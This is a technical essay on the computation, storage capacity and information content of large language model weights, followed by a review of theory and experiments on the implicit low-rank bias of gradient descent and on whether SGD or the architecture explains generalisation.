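The press has reported the hardware for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, but no FLOP total. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* mentions 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds a duration of 90 to 120 days without explaining where it comes from. At the speed Meta got from its older H100s, that many processors would perform 3 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in that time. Blackwell processors are faster, so the total could be several times higher, but it could also be lower if OpenAI did not use all of them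 for the whole period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the computing capacity that five large developers use for research, training and serving customers, so it does not show how much computation went into any single model.

### A short program and a very large file

The program behind all this computation can be short. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a 200-line script that trains and runs a small model similar to GPT-2, using plain Python without the usual libraries. In *microgpt*, he writes that the file contains the data set, the conversion of text into tokens, the calculation of gradients, the network, the Adam rule for taking steps, and the loops for training and generating text. He adds that "everything else is just efficiency". According to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, by emharsha1812, an earlier version had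 243 lines, and Karpathy cut it to 200 by simplifying the part that computes gradients.

The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. If the lines in Karpathy's script average 50 characters, the script takes up about 10 kilobytes, so the weights are about 76 million times as large.

His remark about efficiency fits the basic algorithm better than training at full scale. While training its V4 models, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the loss, which came back after it restarted from an earlier point. It stopped them by having the router use slightly outdated weights to choose experts and by capping some activations. Both measures change what the model computes, not just how fast. DeepSeek wrote that it does not fully understand why they work.

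A bigger problem with the comparison is that the script, though tiny, cannot produce a large model's weights without the training text, which takes up much more space than the weights. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of data, about 28 times the size of its largest model's weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) allows four bytes per token. At that rate, the training text for Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 62 terabytes, compared with 810 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes each.

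### How many bits a weight holds

A file's size is only an upper limit on the information in it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much transformers store. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can improve its predictions only by memorising. As the data sets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-type models. On increasingly large data sets that did contain patterns, the models memorised until their capacity was full, then began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples.

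Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a lower figure of about 2 bits per weight, but they measured a different quantity, the amount of knowledge that models had stored about people in synthetic biographies. According to the review of the evidence in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), the models reached 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100 exposures.

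Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge they measured, but using 4 bits cut that knowledge to 0.7 bits per weight. At least half of a standard 16-bit file was therefore unnecessary for storing these facts. Their results for mixtures of experts also show that the number of active weights is the wrong measure of storage capacity. Models with 32 experts used 8.8 percent of their weights at a time, but ordinary models with the same total number of weights had only 1.3 times their capacity.

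If Llama 3.1 405B can also store 3.6 bits per weight, its total capacity is about 180 gigabytes. This is a large extrapolation, since the biggest model Morris and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights. Meta trained Llama on about 39 tokens per weight, so its capacity is less than a tenth of a bit per token. The model could memorise some passages but not all of its training text word for word, and it had to predict the rest from regularities that many passages share.

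Bits per weight measure how much information a network has stored, but not how well that information is organised. A network that has memorised random strings can store as many bits as one that has learned grammar.

### Logical depth

In *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, the physicist Charles Bennett defined organisation as logical depth, a measure that depends on the work needed to produce an object. An object is deep if the shortest computer program that produces it takes a long time to run. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits are shallow too, because their shortest program has to contain roughly the whole list, and printing a list is quick. Complexity Explorer, an educational site on complexity science, quotes the idea that deep objects contain "internal evidence of a nontrivial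 causal history".

Computational universality is the ability to carry out any computation. Bennett preferred logical depth as a measure of complexity because universality does not distinguish a system that has behaved in complex ways from one that only could. Similarly, a measure based on architecture alone would not distinguish a trained network from one with random weights.

Training can take 10²⁵ operations, but this does not show that the resulting weights are deep, because the training recipe is not their shortest description. The code may be only 200 lines, but the description must also include the training data. For the largest K2-Horizon model, that brings it to over 20 terabytes. A program that simply contains the weights and prints them needs only 758 gigabytes and finishes quickly.

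One way around this is to treat the data as given and ask how long a short program takes to turn them into the weights. Training is then a short program that takes a long time to run, but the weights would be deep only if no program of similar length were much faster. The total compute used in training cannot prove that no such program exists. The program must also reproduce the weights exactly. Small differences in rounding can make two runs of the same training recipe end with different weights, and DeepSeek had to write special software to make its calculations repeatable to the last bit.

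Treating the data as given also leaves out the work of producing them. People wrote much of the text, and about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's training data are synthetic. If a model's weights have any depth, some of it may come from the text rather than the training.

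## What is proved about gradient descent on stacked matrices

Gradient descent has no term that rewards simple weights, and the amount of compute it uses does not show what kind of weights it finds. For deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity in between, theorists have worked out much of the answer. A network of this kind with N layers computes

output = W_N × … × W₂ × W₁ × input

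The extra layers add nothing to what the network can represent, but they change how it learns. When gradient descent adjusts a single matrix, the speed of each change depends only on the data and the remaining error, but when it adjusts several matrices multiplied together, the speed also depends on how large those matrices already are. Under certain conditions, this makes training favour products of low rank. The results showing this are the main theoretical support for the structure claim.

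### Two weights in a row

Take a network with one weight per layer, so that an input x gives the output b × a × x. Call the product of the weights u, and let s be the value it should have. If the loss is ½(s − u)², its gradient is −b(s − u) for the weight a and −a(s − u) for the weight b. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous motion called gradient flow, in which each weight moves at a rate equal to minus its gradient:

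da/dt = b(s − u)

db/dt = a(s − u)

The product rule of calculus then gives the rate for u:

du/dt = b × da/dt + a × db/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If a and b start out equal, they have equal rates and stay equal, which theorists call a balanced start. Both a² and b² are then equal to u, and the equation becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

A single weight w trained on the same loss would obey dw/dt = s − w. The second layer adds the factor 2u, so a product near zero barely moves, however large the error is. It speeds up as it grows and slows down as it approaches s, which gives an S-shaped curve. If u starts at u₀, it reaches half of s at the time

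t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

Saxe and colleagues (2013) derived and solved this equation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. They also showed that the training of a network with full matrices can split into independent copies of the equation, one for each direction in the singular value decomposition of the matrix that best fits the data. Each copy has its own u, and its s is the singular value for that direction. The split happens if the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights already line up with those directions.

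### Strong directions first

Suppose the matrix to be learned has singular values of 4, 1 and 0.25, and every direction starts at a strength of 0.001. The three directions reach half their final strength at times of about 1.04, 3.45 and 11.0.

| Time | Learned value, strength 4 | Learned value, strength 1 | Learned value, strength 0.25 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.53 |
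| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.0005 |

At time 2 the product is nearly rank one. In a single matrix that starts at zero, by contrast, each direction reaches half its strength at time 0.69, whatever that strength is. At time 2 the single matrix's learned values are 3.46, 0.86 and 0.22, each 86 percent of its target. The data and the loss are the same in both cases, so the ordering comes from the second layer.

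The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which has singular values 3 and 1, illustrates this. At time 2, a two-layer network with the same tiny initialization has learned roughly the rows (1.50, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.50). It has learned the direction in which both inputs count equally, but it still hardly distinguishes between them. By time 6, each entry is within 0.01 of its target value.

In these examples, the product of the matrices has lower rank than the target only if training stops early. The training data determine every entry of the target, so a network that trains for long enough learns all of its directions.

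The loss also falls in stages. If a and b are both zero, both rates are zero and the network never learns, although other weights would fit better. A point where the gradient is zero but some move would still lower the loss is called a saddle point. Training that starts near zero stays near that point for a while, then moves quickly towards a second saddle point, where the network has learned only the strongest direction, and repeats this for the remaining directions. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Starting closer to zero lengthens the stages. With 0.000001 in place of 0.001, the half-times become 1.9, 6.9 and 24.9.

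### Filling in missing entries

The order of learning matters more when more than one answer fits the data. Suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), and the task is to fill in the missing entry. Any number fits the three known entries. The missing entry has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent on the matrix itself leaves it at its starting value, say 0. Filling in 4 gives a matrix of rank one, with singular values 5 and 0. Filling in 1 gives singular values 3 and 1, whose sum, 4, is the smallest possible. This sum is called the nuclear norm, and mathematicians often use it as a substitute for rank because it is much easier to minimise. In this example, minimising the nuclear norm gives a different answer from minimising rank.

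Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied a larger version of the problem. They tried to recover a 50 by 50 matrix of rank two from 300 measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. Many matrices fit the measurements, because there were 2,500 entries to find. Gradient descent on two factors, with small steps and a start close to zero, still reconstructed the original well, even though the factors were large enough to produce a matrix of any rank. Gradient descent on the matrix itself also fit the measurements exactly but reconstructed the original poorly. When the researchers used only 25 measurements, far too few to recover the original, the factored version still found solutions with a low nuclear norm.

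They conjectured that, as the steps and the starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient descent on two factors always finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved it only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying any two of them in either order gives the same result. Measurements that reveal single entries generally do not commute, so the proof did not cover the ordinary task of filling in a matrix's missing entries.

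*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to doubt the conjecture. First, it extends the proof for commuting measurements to any number of layers, so if nuclear norm were the right description in general, depth would make no difference. But when the researchers filled in 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from a small number of known entries, networks with three or four layers were much more accurate than networks with two. Second, they compared the networks' solutions with the one that has the smallest nuclear norm. With many known entries, the solutions all agreed. With few, the networks found matrices with higher nuclear norm but lower effective rank, a measure that counts small singular values only in part. These differences were larger for three-layer networks than for two-layer ones.

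The disagreement appeared only when data were scarce because, with enough entries, the solution with the lowest nuclear norm is usually also the one with the lowest rank. Arora and colleagues noticed a similar gap in Gunasekar and colleagues' experiments with few measurements.

### How depth strengthens the bias

Arora and colleagues explained the effect of depth by how fast singular values change. In a network with N layers, a singular value changes at a speed proportional to its current size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. With one layer the power is 0, so size has no influence. The power is 1 for two layers and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as layers are added. For the same pull from the data, a singular value one tenth as large as another grows a tenth as fast with two layers and about a twentieth as fast with three.

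For a single direction with a balanced start, the same calculation as before gives

du/dt = N × u^(2 − 2/N) × (s − u)

Solving this for the three strengths used above gives the following half-times, with a start at 0 for one layer and at 0.001 for the others:

| Layers | Strength 4 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 9.15 | 34.5 |

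With three layers, the wait between the first direction and the second is nearly three times as long as with two. When more than one matrix fits the known entries, a network that learns this way can often fit them with the first few directions. After that, no error remains to make the other directions grow.

### Is any norm being minimised?

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) shows that gradient descent on deep matrix factorisations does not, in general, minimise the nuclear norm or any other norm (a measure of a matrix's overall size). It describes a matrix completion problem in which every norm of the learned matrix grows without limit as the training loss approaches zero.

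A matrix with the rows (?, 1) and (1, 0) shows how this can happen. The determinant of a 2 by 2 matrix is the product of the entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two, and its absolute value equals the product of the singular values. Here the determinant is −1 whatever the missing entry is, so every exact fit has a negative determinant. For about half of random starts, the product of the layer matrices begins with a positive determinant. To change its sign, a singular value would have to pass through zero, but in a balanced network with two or more layers, the singular value's rate of change falls toward zero as it gets close.

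The determinant therefore stays positive, so the network can approach an exact fit only by making the missing entry very large. When the two known 1s are right and the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.01, the missing entry must be over 100. When the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.00001, the missing entry must be over 100,000. The larger singular value grows without limit while the smaller one shrinks towards zero, so the matrix approaches rank one. Setting the missing entry to 0 would give an exact fit with a nuclear norm of only 2, but the network moves away from that solution.

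Razin and Cohen's result does not depend on norms becoming infinite. If the known entry is slightly different from zero, the norms stay finite but can still end up arbitrarily far above the minimum. When that entry is 0.01, for example, a positive determinant requires a missing entry over 100, although a matrix with a nuclear norm of about 2 would also fit the known entries.

In the same year, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) proposed describing gradient descent by a procedure instead of a norm. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* gives theoretical and experimental evidence that gradient flow on two factors, from a vanishingly small start, is equivalent to a procedure called Greedy Low-Rank Learning. This procedure looks for a good fit at the lowest rank and raises the rank only when necessary. In the example with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), a rank-one matrix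 already fits, so the procedure fills in 4, while minimizing the nuclear norm would give 1. Li and colleagues used the equivalence to construct counterexamples that refute the 2017 conjecture.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it adds directions one at a time and does not search all matrices of a given rank. It is therefore a rule of thumb for finding low rank and can miss the lowest. The equivalence also depends on assumptions that Li and colleagues consider reasonable, and it covers products of two matrices.

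### Larger steps and weight decay

Nearly all of these proofs use gradient flow, while a computer takes steps of a definite size. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) gives proofs for such steps in a simpler kind of network, with any number of layers. Each matrix in a diagonal network has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so every input has its own chain of weights. The singular values are the absolute values of the products along these chains, and the counterpart of low rank is a sparse solution, one with few nonzero products.

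Earlier work had shown that gradient flow from a small start leads to almost sparse solutions. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut proved that gradient descent and SGD also converge, under a realistic limit on the step size. A previous proof had required impractically small steps. The solution is the one that gradient flow would reach from slightly different starting weights, and this difference goes to zero as the step size does. The proof does not cover the harder case of full matrices, whose directions can rotate during training.

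Engineers also commonly add weight decay, a term that pulls every weight towards zero. In the two-weight network, adding ½λ(a² + b²) to the loss changes the equation to

du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u)

Directions weaker than λ now shrink to zero, and each of the others weakens by λ. With λ at 0.3, the strengths 4, 1 and 0.25 become 3.7, 0.7 and 0, so the rank falls from three to two and stays there. The same penalty on a single matrix would divide every strength by 1.3, giving 3.08, 0.77 and 0.19, and leave the rank at three. Here the preference for low rank no longer depends on when training stops. But the result can't be credited to gradient descent alone, because engineers added the penalty to the loss.

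The survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists weight decay, depth, small starting weights, and the noise from estimating gradients on small batches as factors that strengthen the greedy bias.

### Lazy and rich training

The size of the starting weights matters so much because large weights can remove the effect of the second layer on learning. Without the assumption of a balanced start, the equation for the two-weight network is du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a starts at 10 and b at 0, their product u starts at 0, but a² + b² starts at 100. To reach a strength of 4, the network only has to raise b to about 0.4, while a goes from 10 to about 10.01. The sum a² + b² hardly changes, so the equation is practically du/dt = 100(s − u), which is the single-layer equation running 100 times as fast. Strengths of 4, 1 and 0.25 all reach the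 halfway point at a time of about 0.007, so the network no longer learns them in order of strength.

With the balanced start at 0.001, by contrast, both weights grow 63-fold, from about 0.03 to 2, to reach a strength of 4, and a² + b² rises from 0.002 to 8. Theorists call training "lazy" when the network fits the data while its weights stay close to their starting values, and "rich" when the weights change substantially.

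Theorists describe the lazy case with the neural tangent kernel. The gradient for an input lists how fast the network's output changes with each weight, and the kernel for two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. It measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for the other. In the two-weight network, the kernel for inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²) × x × x′. If the kernel stays constant, the output changes in proportion to each change in the weights, and theorists can solve the training exactly, as they can for linear regression. The network can still be as nonlinear in its inputs as before, so lazy training does not make it "just matrices".

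Very wide networks can train in either the lazy or the rich way. When a layer has an enormous number of weights, a tiny change in each can add up to a large change in the output. Simon and colleagues explain that the result depends on how fast engineers shrink the final layer's starting weights as the network gets wider. If they divide the weights by the square root of the width (100 for a width of 10,000), training becomes lazy in the limit of infinite width. Dividing by the width itself keeps training rich, because the weights have to move further to produce the same output.

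Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from earlier work that shows the same contrast in a network with only 200 units. The researchers trained it to imitate a smaller network with three units and multiplied the larger network's output by a fixed number. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved, so the network learned to imitate the smaller one without taking on its internal structure.

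Lazy training limits the structure claim, because a lazily trained matrix is its random starting matrix plus a small change. That change shifts the singular values only slightly, so the trained matrix is about as far from low rank as the random one was. Simon and colleagues regard the lazy limit as unrealistic in important respects, because it leaves out the learning of new features and often leads to overestimates of how much data a network needs. But they cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models, the shorter training that follows the main run, is close to lazy.

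### Word vectors

Matrix factorisation also occurs in a simple language model. Word2vec, an early program for learning word vectors, gives each word two vectors, one as a word and one as context for other words. It scores a pair of words by the dot product of the first one's word vector and the second one's context vector. The table of all scores is therefore a product of two matrices, with no nonlinearity between them.

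The loss is not a squared error, however. In its common form, word2vec learns to tell pairs that occur near each other in real text from randomly chosen pairs, and for a real pair with score z the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). When z is small, this is close to

ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8

At a score of 0.5, the two agree to within 0.001. Adding the corresponding expression for random pairs gives a quadratic loss with a target score for every pair of words. The target is 2(p − q)/(p + q), where p is the share of real pairs that consist of those two words and q is the share of random pairs that do. A pair that occurs three times as often as it would by chance has a target of 1.

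As long as the scores are small, word2vec therefore behaves much like a two-layer factorisation of a table of word statistics, and small initial weights should make it learn the strongest patterns in the table first. The match is not exact because the quadratic loss counts common pairs more heavily than rare ones, so the directions do not separate as neatly as in the equation of Saxe and colleagues. The approximation also breaks down for high scores. For a pair that occurs 100 times as often as chance would predict, the quadratic loss is lowest at a score of 1.96, while the exact loss is lowest at 4.6.

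### Networks with nonlinearities

The exact solution of Saxe and colleagues covers only linear networks. With a nonlinearity, progress in one direction generally affects progress in the others, so the solution no longer holds.

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, proved a weaker result for two-layer networks. These networks use smooth nonlinearities such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble ReLU without its sharp corner. For a network with K outputs, the theorem identifies a part of the first matrix with at most 2K input directions and limits how much each training step can change the rest. Only the starting weights and the first gradient determine this part. With 32 inputs and 4 outputs, as in one of their experiments, most of the learning can take place in 8 of the 32 directions.

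The theorem concerns the change in the weights. In the remaining directions, the matrix keeps roughly its starting weights, so its own rank can stay full. The limit is tight only while the gradient's main directions stay close to those at the start and its other directions stay weak. The researchers checked this by experiment, and they call the extra assumption they use to quantify the limit "quite strict in broader cases".

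Their proof also assumes whitened inputs, squared error, small steps, a small starting matrix with perpendicular columns, a second matrix that training leaves fixed, and fewer than half as many outputs as inputs. In experiments, they relaxed several of these conditions. Deeper networks and networks trained with Adam, Muon or SGD with momentum showed the same concentration. Networks whose matrices were restricted to the identified directions classified images almost as well as full networks. With ReLU, which has a sharp corner, the weights changed noticeably more in the directions where they had barely changed in networks with smooth activations.

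*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) studies individual gradients instead of the whole course of training. It proves that the gradient for the first matrix of a two-layer network is usually close to a matrix of rank one or two. One part comes from the remaining errors and the other from a dominant direction in the inputs, and ReLU weakens the part that comes from the errors. Earlier proofs required all directions in the inputs to be equally strong, but this theorem does not.

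But a low-rank gradient does not by itself lead to low-rank weights. A hundred steps of rank two can add up to a change of rank 200 if each points in new directions. The sum has low rank only if the steps keep returning to the same few directions. Xu and colleagues tried to show that they do.

An experiment on small networks is evidence against treating low rank as the normal outcome. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) tracked the stable rank of the activations in 4,084 training runs with varied depths, nonlinearities and training rules. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In 43 percent of the runs, it stayed above 1.5 in every layer at every check. Another 27 percent were stuck near rank one, and almost none of these learned the task. Most were already near rank one at the first check, so low rank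 in these runs was an early failure rather than a simple solution that training had found.

These percentages depend heavily on the settings, and a threshold of 1.5 is low for "high rank". The networks were trained on 32 examples of random numbers, and the rank measured was that of the activations, which can differ from that of the weights. Still, the runs that dropped to a low rank and then recovered did best on average. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracks the singular values of the weights themselves in more practical networks, including language models.

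### Which assumptions language models break

Training a language model violates at least one condition of every theorem described here.

| Assumption | Where the proofs use it | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| No nonlinearity | All results on deep linear networks and matrix factorisation | Softmax, normalisation and nonlinear feed-forward layers |
| Vanishingly small steps | Saxe, Gunasekar, Li and their colleagues | About a million steps of definite size, usually with Adam or a similar rule |
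| Squared error | Saxe, Gunasekar, Xu and their colleagues | Negative logarithm of the next token's probability |
| Whitened inputs | Saxe, Xu and their colleagues | Some tokens and directions are far more common than others |
| Outputs fewer than half the inputs | Xu and colleagues | About 50,000 token scores from vectors of several thousand numbers |

Some of these violations may matter little. Xu and colleagues still found concentrated changes with other losses, other training rules and unwhitened inputs, though only in small networks.

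A more serious problem is that the proofs of greedy learning require starting weights near zero, and practical networks start with larger ones. A standard rule gives the entries of an n by n matrix a typical size of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for n = 4,096. Although these entries are small, the singular values of such a matrix range from near 0 to about 2. Arora and colleagues used entries of about 0.001 in their experiments on 100 by 100 matrices, so the largest singular value of each factor was about 0.02. A hundredfold difference in each factor becomes a ten-thousandfold difference in the product of two. Practical networks can still train richly from their larger starting weights.

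The results on missing entries also assume that many solutions fit the data exactly, and concern which of these training reaches. But Llama 3.1 405B could not have memorised all of its training text. Its training loss stays well above zero, so weak directions continue to receive a training signal. Theorems about exact fits do not establish whether those directions stay small.

Within a transformer, the theory comes closest to applying in the attention layers. The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, with no nonlinearity between them, so they form a two-layer linear network. Weight decay on the two matrices favours a product with a low nuclear norm, as in the two-weight example. But softmax turns the scores into attention weights before they affect the output, and the rest of the model keeps changing during training. The product therefore has no fixed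 target matrix whose singular values could set the order of learning.

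## Same architecture, different ways of finding the weights

Gradient descent favours low rank in stacked matrices, but that may not be why large networks end up with simple solutions. The architecture alone might favour them, so that almost any method of finding weights that fit the data would produce simple solutions. Researchers test this by keeping the architecture and training data fixed and changing only how they choose the weights.

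### Guess-and-check

When a network has far more weights than training examples, many different settings of the weights can usually fit the examples. Some of these settings generalise, meaning the network also gives right answers on new examples, and others do not. According to the volume hypothesis, the settings that generalise take up much more of the space of possible weights than the other settings that fit the data. If so, a fitting network picked at random would usually generalise, and gradient descent would only be a faster way to find a fitting network.

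*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called guess-and-check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, redrawing all of them until the network classifies every training example correctly. The network was LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights. It had to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits (from the MNIST dataset) or of small photographs (from CIFAR-10). The training sets had 2 to 32 images and the test set had 10,000.

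The researchers found that some weights let LeNet classify every training image correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the randomly drawn networks did much better than linear models, and their reported test accuracy was comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

The researchers compared only networks with similar losses, however. Doubling the weights of one ReLU layer doubles LeNet's outputs without changing which class scores higher, but it lowers the loss of a network that already classifies the examples correctly. They therefore rescaled the weights before computing the loss, then grouped the networks by loss. In slides titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, they wrote that without this grouping SGD "would perform much much better", because guessing mostly finds solutions with higher losses. Comparing networks at equal loss leaves out any advantage SGD gets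 from reaching lower losses.

### How starting weights changed the result

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, using each method to produce 2,000 networks that fit those images. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, guess-and-check averaged 82.8 percent accuracy on the test images and SGD averaged 83.6 percent. When SGD started from smaller weights, scaled by a standard rule, its average rose to 96.3 percent.

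The large starting weights had stopped SGD too early. They produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network gets the training images right. With two classes, the loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^z) as z grows, where z is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. This rate is 0.27 when z is 1, but about 0.000000002 when z is 20, and training practically stops. Guess-and-check does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer never changes the network's answers.

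An accuracy of 82.8 percent is far above the 50 percent expected from chance, so the architecture accounts for much of the accuracy without gradient descent. But SGD with proper initialization cut the error rate from 17.2 percent to 3.7 percent. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fit all the training images, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The best solutions therefore take up only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data, contrary to the strongest version of the volume hypothesis.

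Making the network wider improved SGD but left guess-and-check about the same. Chiang and colleagues had reported that randomly drawn networks also improve with width when compared at equal loss. Peleg and Hein showed that this result depends on how the weights are rescaled. When they rescaled by how sharply the output changes with the input, the randomly drawn networks got worse with width. They relied instead on average accuracy, which needs no rescaling. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and either hurt SGD or did not affect it, but Peleg and Hein did not claim this would hold with more training data.

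### Why randomly drawn networks tend to be simple

If every way of labelling the test images were equally likely, guess-and-check could not beat chance. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how unequal the chances are in a system small enough to study closely. The inputs were the 128 possible lists of seven bits. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

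The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by the length of its list of 128 outputs after compression.

The probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K. There are about a thousand times as many functions with complexity 20 as with complexity 10, but each is only about a thousandth as likely, so the two groups have about the same total probability. A randomly drawn network therefore has a good chance of computing a simple function, whereas a function picked uniformly at random from all 2¹²⁸ would almost certainly be complex.

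Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs with a variant of SGD and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of them uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the test half. To see whether SGD could favour simple functions on its own, they weakened the random networks' preference for simplicity by drawing the initial weights with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this no longer made up for the much larger number of complex functions. Networks trained from these weights generalised much worse than those trained from the original weights when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

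This experiment changed two things at once, since the larger weights were also the starting point for SGD. Peleg and Hein's results show that a bad starting point alone can hold SGD back. Mingard and colleagues provide further evidence, having accurately predicted how complex the trained functions would be by combining the probabilities from random drawing with the effect of the training data.

Their method comes from Bayesian statistics. The prior is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function. The posterior keeps only the functions that get every training label right, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. Guess-and-check draws from this posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the posterior with how often SGD reached each function, for several standard networks and data sets. The two correlated closely, and the paper concluded that SGD is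 not the main source of the preference for simple functions. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation used to estimate the posterior requires infinitely wide networks.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mingard and colleagues ask why networks with so many weights generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. A bias built into the architecture could explain most of the rise from 50 to 83 percent without explaining the rise from 83 to 96.

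*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result that helps explain where such a preference comes from. A small network fits inside a larger one in an enormous number of ways. For instance, if a spare unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Settings with exact zeros take up no volume when weights vary continuously, so the proof also has to show that slightly shifting all the weights barely changes the output.

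Suppose that a ReLU network of width w and depth d can reproduce the correct answers. Madhow and Wang draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, evenly from all those that fit n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of new inputs on which it errs is at most about

w × d × W × D / n

If the small network has width 10 and depth 3 and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million weights, so the number of examples needed depends on more than the number of weights. The theorem also covers wrong training labels, but its guarantee is then much weaker. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the limit becomes roughly W × ε. At a width of 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

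### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that guess-and-check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. They used Gunasekar and colleagues' task of recovering a low-rank matrix from too few measurements, but also allowed a nonlinearity between the factors. The width, which is the size of the inner matrices, is always large enough for the product to have full rank.

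Their first theorem is that, as the width goes to infinity, guess-and-check becomes no better at getting the unmeasured part of the matrix right than a single random draw that ignores the data. When the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, the gap between the two probabilities of success shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. The theorem assumes that the nonlinearity is antisymmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Tanh satisfies this condition, as does having no nonlinearity, but ReLU does not. It also assumes that the random weights shrink in the usual way as the width grows, and that the training error only has to fall below a fixed threshold.

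The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) shows why. If the factors had inner width 1, every product would have rank one, and the missing entry would have to be 4. With very wide factors, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the four entries are practically independent. Keeping only the draws that match the three known entries then gives almost no information about the fourth.

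Gradient descent avoids this failure. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier proof that it closely recovers the matrix at any width when the network has two layers and no nonlinearity, and training uses small steps and very small starting weights. The proof requires measurements that approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Drawing weights at random in the same architecture loses the preference for low rank, so here that preference comes from gradient descent.

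Increasing depth has the opposite effect. In the second theorem, the probability that guess-and-check fails to recover the matrix falls at least as fast as 1/depth. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, because the strongest direction outgrows the others as layers are added. If such a matrix matches the three known entries in the example, the missing entry must be close to 4. The theorem does not cover that example, because it requires the same kind of measurements as the gradient descent proof. It also assumes no nonlinearity, a rank-one target, and that each random product is scaled to a fixed size.

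The researchers tested both effects on 5 by 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements and eight trials per setting. With two layers, guess-and-check got worse as the width grew, until it did no better than chance. At width 5, it improved as they added layers, up to ten, and approached the accuracy of gradient descent. Gradient descent did well throughout, but less well with leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. With ordinary ReLU, guess-and-check took too many draws to find a fit.

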